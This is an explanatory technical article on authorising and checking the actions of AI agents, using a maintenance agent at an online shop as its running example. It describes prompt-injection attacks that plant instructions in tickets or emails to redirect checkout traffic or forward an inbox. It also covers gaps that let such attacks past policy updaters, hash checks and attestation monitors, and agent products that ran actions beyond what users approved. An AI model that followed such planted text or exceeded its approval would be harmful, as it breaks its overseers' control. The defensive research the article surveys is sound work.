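1. The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For each request, the harness signs a short statement with the private key. The statement contains the request's address and type, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
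4. The load balancer checks that the signature matches the key named in the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature that DPoP requires. DPoP doesn't help if the thief also controls the machine that holds the key, or if a customer's ticket misleads the agent, because the harness then signs the harmful request.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI sales chat agent. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept data about their clients. Larry Kovalsky, of the security vendor Netskope, writes that the attackers copied data from more than 700 organisations and searched it for further credentials. Google's threat intelligence team dated the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

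The attackers used the agent's tokens directly, so even a perfectly reliable model would have made no difference. According to Salesloft, which relied on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the attackers first entered Salesloft's GitHub account and then Drift's cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens. This contradicts Kovalsky's claim that nobody had to breach Drift.

Binding the tokens to a key would have stopped the attackers only if they couldn't reach the key from inside Drift's environment. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have been enough, because the revoked credentials included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage however the attackers got in. If a customer had allowed Drift only to add new sales contacts, a thief with Drift's token could have added contacts but not exported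 the client database.

An agent's access tends to grow unnoticed. Kovalsky calls this "authority drift". An agent may inherit the rights of a system it connects to, a developer may add a tool to solve an immediate problem, or someone may grant broad access because it is quicker to set up. Each step may look reasonable, but nobody reviews the agent's combined access.

### The intersection rule

A simple rule keeps delegated authority narrow. The agent may do only what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task needs, all at once:

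$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Each *P* is a set of permissions, and the symbol ∩ means the permissions that the sets have in common. For the engineer's request to repair server 2, the result might look like this:

| Permission | Engineer | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of server 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
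| Take server 2 out of rotation and put it back | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the service on server 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the other three servers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Send checkout traffic to a new address | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open customer records | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The engineer and the agent are both allowed to edit the load balancer's configuration, so only the task's limits on permissions prevent the redirected checkout. The agent must not decide what the task needs, just as it must not decide the class of a change. The operations team can list the permissions for each common fault in advance, and the authorisation server can apply that list.

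The user's permissions limit the agent when the user has fewer permissions than the agent does. If a support employee may read tickets but not logs or servers, the agent can only read tickets for her. This rule would also have stopped the insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's example who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, because he had no right to delete them himself.

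Suppose the maintenance agent now starts a sub-agent to search the logs of server 2. The same rule applies again, with the parent's effective permissions in place of the user's:

$$P_{\text{sub}} = P_{\text{effective}} \cap P_{\text{sub-agent}} \cap P_{\text{subtask}}$$

Even if the shop registered this sub-agent with permission to read and delete the logs of all four servers, it can only read server 2's logs during this repair, because its parent isn't allowed to delete logs and the repair concerns only that server. No sub-agent can have more authority than the agent that started it, however long the chain becomes.

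The calculation is easy, but the last system in the chain needs the right information to enforce the result. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access control vendor Permit.io, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. Service C often receives B's credential without the original user's limits, so it may allow everything B is permitted to do. The nested list of parties in a token exchange doesn't solve this by itself, because RFC 8693 bars systems from basing access decisions on earlier actors in the list.

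### Where the rule does not fit

On most nights, an alarm or a ticket starts the maintenance agent, and there is no human user. If the rule treats the missing user as having no permissions, it blocks every action. If the organization uses the owner's permissions instead, the agent has as much authority as the head of operations.

The operations team can instead issue a standing mandate, a written grant of authority that takes the user's place in the formula. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a useful list from Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, of what any such grant should record. Her subject was government services, but the list also works for the shop:

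| What the grant records | Entry for the night shift |
|---|---|
| Principal, for whom the agent acts | The online shop |
| Grantor, who gives the authority | The head of operations |
| Actor | The maintenance agent, in its approved version |
| Permitted acts and limits | Read tickets and logs, remove one server at a time, restart its service |
| Alone or jointly | Alone for these acts, with an engineer for anything else |
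| Validity and status | Nights only, until the end of the quarter, currently active |
| Further delegation | Only to sub-agents that read logs |

Like any wider permission, the mandate needs its own change record and a second person's approval.

Some services exist to do things that their users can't do directly. A support employee may need to know whether the checkout works but have no access to the server logs. The rule, strictly applied, would stop the agent from finding out for her. The shop can offer a separate function that reads the logs under its own authority and returns only "working" or "faulty". The employee then needs permission to use this function rather than to read the logs.

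If two engineers must jointly approve a new checkout address, neither has that permission alone, so the intersection of their individual rights does not include it. The authorisation server has to treat the pair as a single authority.

The task's set of permissions is the hardest to define, because when a fault is unfamiliar, nobody knows beforehand which systems the agent will need. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The shop could start an unfamiliar task with read-only permission and issue a second token once the agent has found the fault. This takes some time, and someone or something must judge the agent's diagnosis before the repair begins.

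### Describing authority more precisely

The rule is only as precise as the permissions it compares. Traditional OAuth tokens list scopes, which are short labels such as "edit load balancer". Under that label, removing a server and redirecting the checkout are the same permission. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let a program describe what it wants in structured fields instead:

```json
{
  "type": "load_balancer_change",
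  "actions": ["remove_from_rotation"],
  "server": "server-2"
}
```

The authorisation server can approve this description and include it in the token, and a gateway in front of the load balancer can reject anything else. Without that check, a load balancer that reads only the old label would still accept the redirection. RAR became an IETF standard in 2023, as RFC 9396. It supplies the format, but the shop has to define most of the fields and make the gateway compare each action with the token before the action runs.

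Transaction Tokens track a request along the chain from agent A to service C. When a request enters the company's systems, a token service issues a short-lived, signed token that records who started the request and what it is for. Each service sends this token with its own credential to the next service. When the log-reading sub-agent contacts the log store, the store can check that the request began with the repair of server 2 and refuse to return the logs of server 3. A compromised service along the chain can't change the token without invalidating the signature.

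The IETF's OAuth working group has been drafting Transaction Tokens, and in August 2026 NIST still described the specification as "looking at ways" to carry this information. The tokens are meant for systems that trust the same token service. If an outside company runs the shop's log search, the shop needs another way to pass on its limits, such as a separate narrow token for that company.

### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

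NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, took up the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, who mostly asked questions. Should an agent's identity be permanent or last only for a task? How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action? What should happen if it combines data from several sources and the user has no right to see the result? They listed OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM among the standards to test, and limited the project to agents inside companies, excluding external agents from untrusted sources.

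The center received about 650 replies by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to design new ones. The center has since decided to cover consumers' agents as well.

Companies and researchers had made similar requests in a separate NIST consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists agent identity and narrowly limited credentials among the most frequent requests. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, said in its reply that the access systems organisations have put in place do not match the fine-grained control that people and agents expect.

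In its 27 August post on outdated identity practices, NIST criticises excessive reliance on human approval, shared logins, long-lived keys, broad access and agents that run under a local user's account. NIST argues that these problems are decades old and that the main tools against them exist. A reader objected in a comment that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The objection is correct, as the redirected checkout shows, but it supports adding further checks alongside identity controls.

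The third step came on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and colleagues, 2026) set out ten tenets. By then NIST called AI "super intelligence" (SI), a term that an executive order in September had required federal agencies to use. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, which the organisation can trace to whoever launched the agent. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when more is at stake. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST considers several of these measures, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules, necessary together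 to guard against a confused deputy.

NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update reports this without naming the tenets concerned, but NIST's August post identifies several gaps:

- **Consumers' agents.** A company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. Work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, on credentials that tie an agent to its user was still at an early stage.
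- **Authority across a chain.** Transaction Tokens and related specifications were still developing ways to narrow authority at each handover.
- **Requests for human approval.** NIST suggested that there may be no standards for when and how an agent should ask a person.

According to the post, organisations also don't always use the controls available to them. Many companies, including some that have adopted zero trust, don't wait until a task needs access before granting it. In a May 2026 survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders, sponsored by Netskope, 78% agreed that organisations should manage agents within zero trust, but only 11% said their agency had fully integrated AI into it.

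NCCoE plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with complete example systems. The center accepts comments on *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* with no set deadline. According to FedScoop, one planned demonstration concerns agents in software development and operations, which is close to the maintenance agent's work.

The remaining gaps affect some organisations more than others. Eichholtzer rated government services as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but described the means of confirming that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as still "to be built". A public office has to judge agents it didn't create, acting for people whose other permissions it can't see. The shop, however, controls the agent, the authorisation server and all four systems, so it can define and enforce the permitted actions without waiting for a common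 standard.

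## Checking each action before it runs

The maintenance agent's token lists the changes it may make, but the list has no effect unless the policy enforcement point holds each tool call until the policy decision point has checked the call.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the agent has read in the logs that server 2 is out of memory and wants to take it out of rotation. The call goes through six steps:

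1. The model writes a tool call, `set_rotation(server-2, out)`.
2. The harness passes the call to a tool gateway, a program that stands between the agents and their tools. The gateway rejects malformed calls, such as one that names a fifth server.
3. The gateway adds the facts that the decision needs. It takes the agent's identity from the token, the current task from the shop's own records and the number of healthy servers from the load balancer. It takes none of them from the agent's explanation.
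4. The decision point compares all this with the policy and answers "allow", "refuse" or "ask an engineer".
5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway sends the load balancer exactly the call that the decision point saw, with a credential that the agent never holds.
6. The gateway logs the decision and returns the load balancer's reply to the model.

An agent may still be able to finish the repair after a refusal. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for restricting tool calls that can respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message with the reason. It returns the message by default, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish. The shop should limit the number of attempts, because an agent that submits six versions of a refused edit may be following a planted instruction.

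### Where to put the check

The shop can check calls in the harness, in a gateway or in the load balancer itself.

| Place | What it can see | How a call can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Every tool call, including those to built-in tools, and the conversation that led to it | A script that the agent started opens its own connection, or an update removes the check |
| Tool gateway | The exact tool and arguments, from every agent that uses the gateway | The agent uses a built-in tool, or contacts the target directly with another credential |
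| Target system | Every request that arrives, whether from agents, scripts or people, and its own current state | Its rules are too coarse to separate a harmless edit from a harmful one, or it doesn't know the task |

Shi and colleagues built two ways to check an agent's actions before they run. Developers can add Progent to the agent's code with a few lines, and this covers built-in tools too. Users who cannot change the code can send the agent's connections through a proxy, but the proxy misses built-in tools that don't use those connections, often including a coding agent's command line. If an agent finds a token in a file and uses the command line to contact a hosting company, the proxy never receives the call, so only the hosting company can refuse it.

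For the shop, the gateway is the best place for rules that depend on the task. The load balancer should enforce the few limits that must never fail, such as the list of permitted checkout addresses, and accept the agent's edits only through the gateway. Network rules can block other routes to the load balancer.

The gateway also needs a rule for when the decision point doesn't respond. It should refuse edits and restarts, but it could still let the agent read logs for a while, so that the agent can diagnose the problem before the on-call engineer arrives.

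### Why an earlier decision goes stale

Suppose the shop checks the agent only at the start of a one-hour session, at 1:00, when all four servers are healthy and it is right to let the agent restart one. At 1:10 server 4 fails. At 1:12 the agent takes out server 2 for a restart, which the 1:00 check still allows even though it is now the wrong decision, because it leaves two servers to do the work of four.

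Even if the servers have not changed, an engineer may have closed the ticket, a change freeze may have begun, or the agent may have read a customer's message with planted instructions. The agent's identity and token stay the same in each case, so the agent would pass another identity check. This is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want authorization decided at each request.

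The system can still change in the short time between a check and the action it allows. If two agents each ask to remove a server at the same moment, the decision point may count four healthy servers both times and allow both removals. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The load balancer can prevent it by counting the servers and removing one in a single operation, so that the second request fails because only three remain.

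Making a new decision for each call matters less when the call changes nothing. The gateway could reuse a decision about reading logs for a minute or so, but it needs to make a new one for every edit and restart.

### A policy for the maintenance agent

A readable version of the shop's policy might look like this:

```text
FORBID  set_checkout_address   if the address is not on the shop's list
ASK     set_checkout_address   for any address on the list
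ASK     set_time_limit         if the new limit is 2 to 5 seconds
ALLOW   read_ticket, read_log
ALLOW   set_rotation "out"     if it is the task's server
                               and 3 healthy servers stay in rotation
ALLOW   set_rotation "in"      if it is the task's server
                               and it has passed 3 test requests
ALLOW   restart_service        if it is the task's server
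                               and it is out of rotation
REFUSE  everything else
```

The decision point applies the FORBID lines first. An ASK line sends the call to an engineer. "The task's server" comes from the monitoring alarm or from a field that support staff fill in, because an agent that could choose the server could restart any of them.

Each line restricts a tool, a target and the values that the agent may supply. A list of permitted tools alone would be much weaker, because it cannot stop an attacker who needs only a different value in a tool that the task already uses, such as another recipient for a payment. The redirected checkout is an attack of this kind if the agent's task includes editing addresses. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that 85 of the 609 attacks (14%) in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, are also of this kind. The other 524 require a tool that the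 user's task does not, so a list of tools can stop them.

Only some values need a strict rule. *TraceGrant* (2026) separates "authority-bearing" arguments, which determine what an action affects and how far, from "payload" arguments, such as the text of a note. At the shop, the server's name and the checkout address are authority-bearing. A comment the agent adds to a ticket is payload, though it can still do harm if another agent reads it.

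### AuthZEN

The gateway and the decision point may come from different vendors, which then need a common way to exchange questions and answers. AuthZEN, a working group at the OpenID Foundation, provides one in its Authorization API. The gateway's question about server 2 would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "maintenance-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "set_rotation", "properties": {"state": "out"}},
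  "resource": {"type": "server", "id": "server-2"},
  "context":  {"task_server": "server-2", "healthy_after": 3}
}
```

The decision point replies with `{"decision": true}` or `{"decision": false}`. With this format, the shop could replace its decision point without rewriting the gateway, or have several gateways share one.

AuthZEN doesn't supply the policy. It also doesn't verify that three healthy servers would remain, so the answer may be wrong if the gateway collected the wrong facts. A true or false answer can't express "ask an engineer" on its own. The reply can include additional information, but both sides must agree on what it means. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, uses nearly the same four-part question and attaches a list of obligations to each decision, such as getting a person's approval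 or writing an audit entry.

### When an allowed action is the wrong one

Suppose a malicious customer falsely complains that server 2 is losing orders, and a support employee enters server 2 in the ticket. The agent takes the server out of rotation, restarts it and puts it back. The agent has the right identity, and every call satisfies the policy. The attacker has wasted a few minutes of the shop's capacity and could do it again with another complaint.

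The damage is small only because the permission is narrow. Shi and colleagues accept the same limit for Progent, excluding attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one legitimate product over another. Researchers have tried to reduce the remaining risk by writing a new policy for each task and by tracking which data may influence which action.

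### Progent: a policy for each task

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and sending Slack messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts the messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

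The updates are the weak point, because the model that writes them reads the same untrusted text as the agent. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* and the new policy *P′* with a solver, a program that can prove whether any possible call would satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy allows, Progent applies an update automatically only if

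$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other update would expand the agent's permissions and needs approval. Between approvals, the permissions can only shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, where agents work in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel agency and office while attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 79.4% to 76.3%.

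These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies rather than how strong the guarantee is. The first policy, without any updates, already reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the review would not be a heavy burden.

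*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent's updater to loosen the rules. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but the maintenance agent's tickets are not. The shop would have to start from the permissions the operations team lists for each common fault and allow the model only to narrow them.

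### CaMeL: rules for where data may go

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the planning step. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names and dates from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it uses these labels to check whether each value is allowed in its argument.

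For a slow checkout, the program might read the ticket, extract the server's name, search that server's logs and restart the service if its memory is full. A paragraph in the ticket can't add a step that edits the checkout address, because the model that wrote the program never reads the ticket. The paragraph can still change the extracted value, so an attacker might get the agent to restart the wrong server. If the program includes an address, the label prevents the program from using a value from a ticket there.

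According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. In its headline configuration, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

One reason for the loss is that the first model must write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results, and the original tests did the same. The shop could write these descriptions once for its four systems. Troubleshooting is harder to handle this way, because an engineer usually reads one log before deciding which to read next, and a program written in advance has to anticipate every such decision.

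### What the 2026 tests found

Newer tests support the security claims but often find greater drawbacks. Yu and colleagues retested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the open model Gemma 4 26B, alongside their own system, NOMOS, which turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans before it acts, with and without data tracking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used its enforcement program, FORGE, to compare FIDES, a tracking policy that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, with its own policy, which tracks where data came from.

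| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed by the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, banking tasks | 5.6% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks | 0% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| SPA with data tracking | 0% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | Below 1% | 33.2% | 83.7% |
| FORGE with its own policy | Below 1% | 62.5% | 83.7% |

In the banking tests, the comparison agent has no defence. For SPA, it is the same planning agent without tracking, and for FORGE, it is an agent with only its built-in defence. The rows show how much each protection reduces performance, but they can't be used to rank the systems because the comparison agents differ.

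Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent exploited vague requests in two tasks, where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy derived from such a request can't specify the account, so the attacker's number passes. NOMOS allows payments only to parties that the user has named or that appear in the account's history, however the user phrases the request. But in one of the two tasks, the correct account number appears only in the bill, so NOMOS also refuses the legitimate payment. NOMOS's developers ran the comparison themselves on just 16 banking tasks, and the difference in completed tasks between Progent and NOMOS is not statistically significant.

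In the SPA result, planning first limited the attackers to four successes in 949 attack runs, about 0.4%. Adding data tracking stopped those four but lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs ended because a check blocked the use of untrusted output from one tool as an argument in a more trusted one. Much of the maintenance agent's work depends on this kind of transfer, since it reads logs to find out which server to restart. The shop could make an exception for values that match one of its four servers and keep the strict rule for addresses.

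*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates its own attacks, tested CaMeL and a related system, DRIFT, with newer models. Its results for the two systems include attack success rates from 0% to 6.4% and task completion rates from 26.3% to 66.7%. Better models have evidently not removed the trade-off between security and task completion.

AgentDojo can distort scores measured during attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the benchmark's planted text sometimes overwrites information the task needs. In one case, the attack replaces the contents of the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so even a perfect defence would leave the task unfinished. The completed tasks in the table are unaffected because they come from runs without an attack.

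### Fixed rules and their mistakes

Fixed rules return the same decision for the same input, in microseconds, and an attacker can't change that decision through persuasion. But someone has to write the rules, and a wrong rule fails every time. NOMOS describes wrong rules written by a language model. Given a written instruction to authenticate users before any action, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two that look users up to authenticate them, so nobody could have logged in. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

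Yu and colleagues therefore automatically checked each proposed rule for faults, such as blocking its own precondition or referring to an argument that the tool doesn't have. Of the 79 rules proposed for a simulated airline, ten survived. With these in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For a simulated retailer, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

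A rule can pass such checks and still be too strict. The researchers looked for overly strict rules by replaying the rules over records of an unprotected agent's work. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task. *Sapien* (2026), which tests rules that take earlier steps into account, looks for policies that are too lenient. It replays known attacks against a policy and then has another agent search for a harmful sequence of steps that the policy allows.

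Before switching on its policy, the shop can test it against a month of past repairs to see which rules block ordinary work. It can also run an adversarial search, which would probably find the two server removals if the policy lacked its condition on healthy servers.

### A language model as the judge

A language model could judge requests that no rule covers and explain its decision in plain words, but checking each action this way slows the agent down. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a model checks every state-changing call against a list derived from the written policy, the average simulated conversation took 74% longer.

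Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, went further in October 2026 and built the whole policy decision point from language-model agents. A central agent consults others that specialise in identity, certificates and threats, and any of these three can refuse a request alone. If none does, further agents examine matters such as the device's condition and the data access policy. Each agent returns a trust score *s* and its confidence *c* in that score, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into a weighted average:

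$$T = \frac{\sum c_i s_i}{\sum c_i}$$

It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85 for a classified zone. Because *T* weights each score by the agent's confidence, a warning given with low confidence can have little effect. Suppose three agents give a score of 1 with a confidence of 0.95, while the agent for data access gives 0 with a confidence of 0.3. *T* is then 2.85 divided by 3.15, or 0.90, and the request passes.

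The researchers tested the system on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network, half of which it should have allowed. It judged 95% correctly, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. The printed results table adds up to 78 and 82 requests rather than 80 of each, which hardly affects the conclusion. An ordinary program with the same policies judged all 160 correctly.

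The perfect score is weak evidence for rules in general, because the test requests varied in conditions that rules can easily check, such as an invalid certificate or an outdated patch. The eight errors are more informative because they concern questions with definite answers. If the system wrongly refused 6.25% of the maintenance agent's legitimate calls, and the errors were independent, a repair with ten calls would have a 52% chance of avoiding a wrong refusal.

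The ordinary program judged a request in 0.7 milliseconds. The agents took about 46 seconds when one of the first group refused the request, and 134 seconds when it went through both groups. At 134 seconds each, checking ten legitimate calls would take 22 minutes. The tests ran a small model, Llama 3.1, without a graphics processor. Better hardware would make the agents considerably faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

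Roy and colleagues argue that rules need an administrator to write them and can't recognise new threats. That is a fair point about rules, but their test contained no threats outside the written policies. They also didn't test prompt injection, although their agents read request details that an attacker may be able to influence. They concede that the same request may get different answers at different times.

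This conflicts with NIST's tenets from the same month, which list access decisions that follow fixed rules as one protection against a confused deputy. The formula for *T* is fixed, but a language model produces the scores, so the decision as a whole doesn't follow fixed rules. The shop can still use a model if the model can only add restrictions. The fixed rules decide what the agent may never do, and the model can block a call they allow or send it to an engineer. A planted instruction that fools the model then removes that extra check, but it can't permit a call the fixed rules forbid.

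### Attestation of behaviour

On a supercomputer, an agent may read thousands of shared files and start programs that never pass through a tool gateway. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, November 2026) is a proposal for this setting. It addresses the risk that an agent with valid credentials will follow instructions planted in a data file and send research data out through its normal encrypted connection to its language model. The login system would accept the agent's credentials, and a network filter couldn't read the traffic.

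Attestation usually means proving which software is running, as SPIRE does before it issues a certificate. The proposed system, AEGIS, applies the idea to what the agent does afterwards. Each job receives a signed profile that limits its files, network connections, tools, running time and data flows. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes, the amount of data it moves and the programs it starts. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one agent might write data to a shared file for another to send out. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it or ends it.

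In tests on a single machine, AEGIS detected all 12 attacks (four types, run three times each) in about half a second. That time mostly reflects the test design, since the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection, which is little research data but enough for a password.

The remaining evidence comes from simulations. AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the true rate could be as high as 7%. It detected three of the four attacks without its list of known injection phrases, and none with only rules about file locations. Li and colleagues also simulated up to 500 agents, with a computing overhead of about 4%, but they have not run the system on a large cluster.

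AEGIS depends on a good profile, just as a gateway depends on a good policy, and it detects a violation only after the violation has begun. It would also probably miss the redirected checkout, because the maintenance agent connects to the load balancer and sends a few hundred bytes every night, and AEGIS doesn't examine which setting those bytes change. The gateway can read the new address and refuse it before any customer is affected. AEGIS would be more useful against a script that the agent starts on its own machine, which never passes through the gateway.

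## Tying access to an approved change

An engineer can approve the maintenance agent's request to raise the load balancer's time limit to five seconds, but her approval doesn't restrict what the agent can do unless the access system checks the change record. Without that check, the agent could make the edit before she approves it, repeat it a week later or make a different one.

The shop can join the two systems by using the change record to grant permission. The agent normally has only read access. When someone approves a record, the authorisation server issues a temporary permission for the action, target and time window in that record, and revokes it when the record closes. Routine repairs work the same way, except that the change system approves them automatically as standard changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend part of this arrangement, namely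 issuing just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and revoking the extra rights as soon as the task is finished.

### Products that already link access to changes

Companies already tie access to approved changes for conventional automation. Red Hat (2026) describes connecting its automation platform, Ansible, to ServiceNow, a system for tickets and change records. When an approved change reaches its start time, ServiceNow calls Ansible, which grants administrator rights on the target servers to the account named in the change record. A second call removes those rights at the end time, and Ansible can write the results back to the record.

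Red Hat's sample script restricts when the account can act much more tightly than what it can do. During the change window, the account can run any command as any user without a password. If the target field is empty, the script grants these rights on every server in its inventory. Yet Red Hat recommends limiting the rights to the systems in the change record and failing safely if nobody can validate the change.

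Products for managing administrator access offer similar links. In Delinea's *Privilege Access Workflow Using Incident and Change Management*, access lasts from the planned start of an approved change to its planned end. Users can request a system, a command or a role. However, checking the requested system against those listed in the change is optional, and an administrator can allow access for up to 90 days, which is long for temporary access. ManageEngine accepts a request linked to its own change system only if the change is approved there. HashiCorp's *Just-in-time approval workflow* grants time-limited access after an approval in ServiceNow, PagerDuty or Slack.

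Microsoft sells an agent for Azure, its cloud service, that resembles the shop's. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, a customer can give it read-only access. If it needs to restart a service, it asks an administrator for authorisation, uses the administrator's permissions for that operation and then returns to its own. It does the same when it responds to an incident by itself. This temporary access depends on an administrator's consent rather than on a change record with a target and a time window.

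### The decision rule

For the maintenance agent, the tool gateway applies five checks to every call that would change something:

```text
DECIDE(call, record):
  REFUSE if the agent's certificate is invalid or the record names another agent
  REFUSE if the record is not approved and open, or the time is outside its window
  REFUSE if the tool, target or values differ from the next step of the plan
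  REFUSE if the system is not in the state the plan expects before this step
  REFUSE if the record has no uses left
  OTHERWISE count one use and run the call, in a single operation
```

The fourth check covers the facts the approval relied on, such as the version of the load balancer's configuration and the number of healthy servers. A plan with several steps changes the configuration as it runs, so the plan has to list the configuration expected before each step.

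*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a similar rule, which requires an action to have one complete and current justification when it takes effect. All the checks must apply to the same record. Suppose an engineer approves record A for version 57 of a configuration. Someone then edits the configuration, creating version 58. A second engineer approves record B for version 58 but then withdraws the approval. A gateway that looks for any open approval finds A, and one that looks for any approval of the current version finds B, but neither record is a valid approval of version 58.

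The last line of the rule is hard to carry out when the change system holds the approval and the load balancer holds the setting, because the approval can end between the check and the edit. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a signed permission for one exact action that works once and expires quickly. The load balancer uses up the reservation in the same operation as the edit. If the approval ends after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. With a 30-second lifetime and clocks each accurate to within a second, an edit could go through up to 32 seconds after the reservation was issued.

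### Binding the approval to an exact plan

The third check needs a plan that nobody can alter after the approval. For the new time limit, the change system could store this:

```json
{
  "record": 381,
  "agent": "maintenance-agent",
  "tool": "set_time_limit",
  "servers_in_order": [1, 2, 3, 4],
  "from_seconds": 2,
  "to_seconds": 5,
  "first_configuration": 57,
  "window": "20:30-22:30",
  "max_uses": 4
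}
```

The change system computes a cryptographic hash of the plan and stores it with the approval. Before each step, the gateway computes the hash of the plan it has received. If someone has changed a 5 in the plan to 50, the two hashes differ and the gateway refuses the step.

Two programs may write the same plan with the fields in a different order, which would also change the hash. The RFC 8785 standard prevents this by fixing the field order, number format and spacing. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes signed human decisions for agents that have halted, puts each decision into this form before signing it. It also rejects decisions that are too old or submitted twice. Anyone can compute a hash, so the shop's change system should sign it together with the approver's name and the time.

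Agent products that didn't tie approval to the action have run something other than what the user approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the action went beyond the approval from the start, for example because the screen hid part of the command. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script.

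A hash check can also fail to detect a rewritten script if the hash covers only the command that starts the script. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this could happen in the history of 20 public software projects. In each project, Hossen chose one file that a reviewer might approve and traced the other files that determine what it does. Of the 542 commits (saved changes) that altered any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. The projects vary, and the 95% interval is 36% to 71%. These were ordinary edits, but an attacker could use the same gap. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file did not detect the edit.

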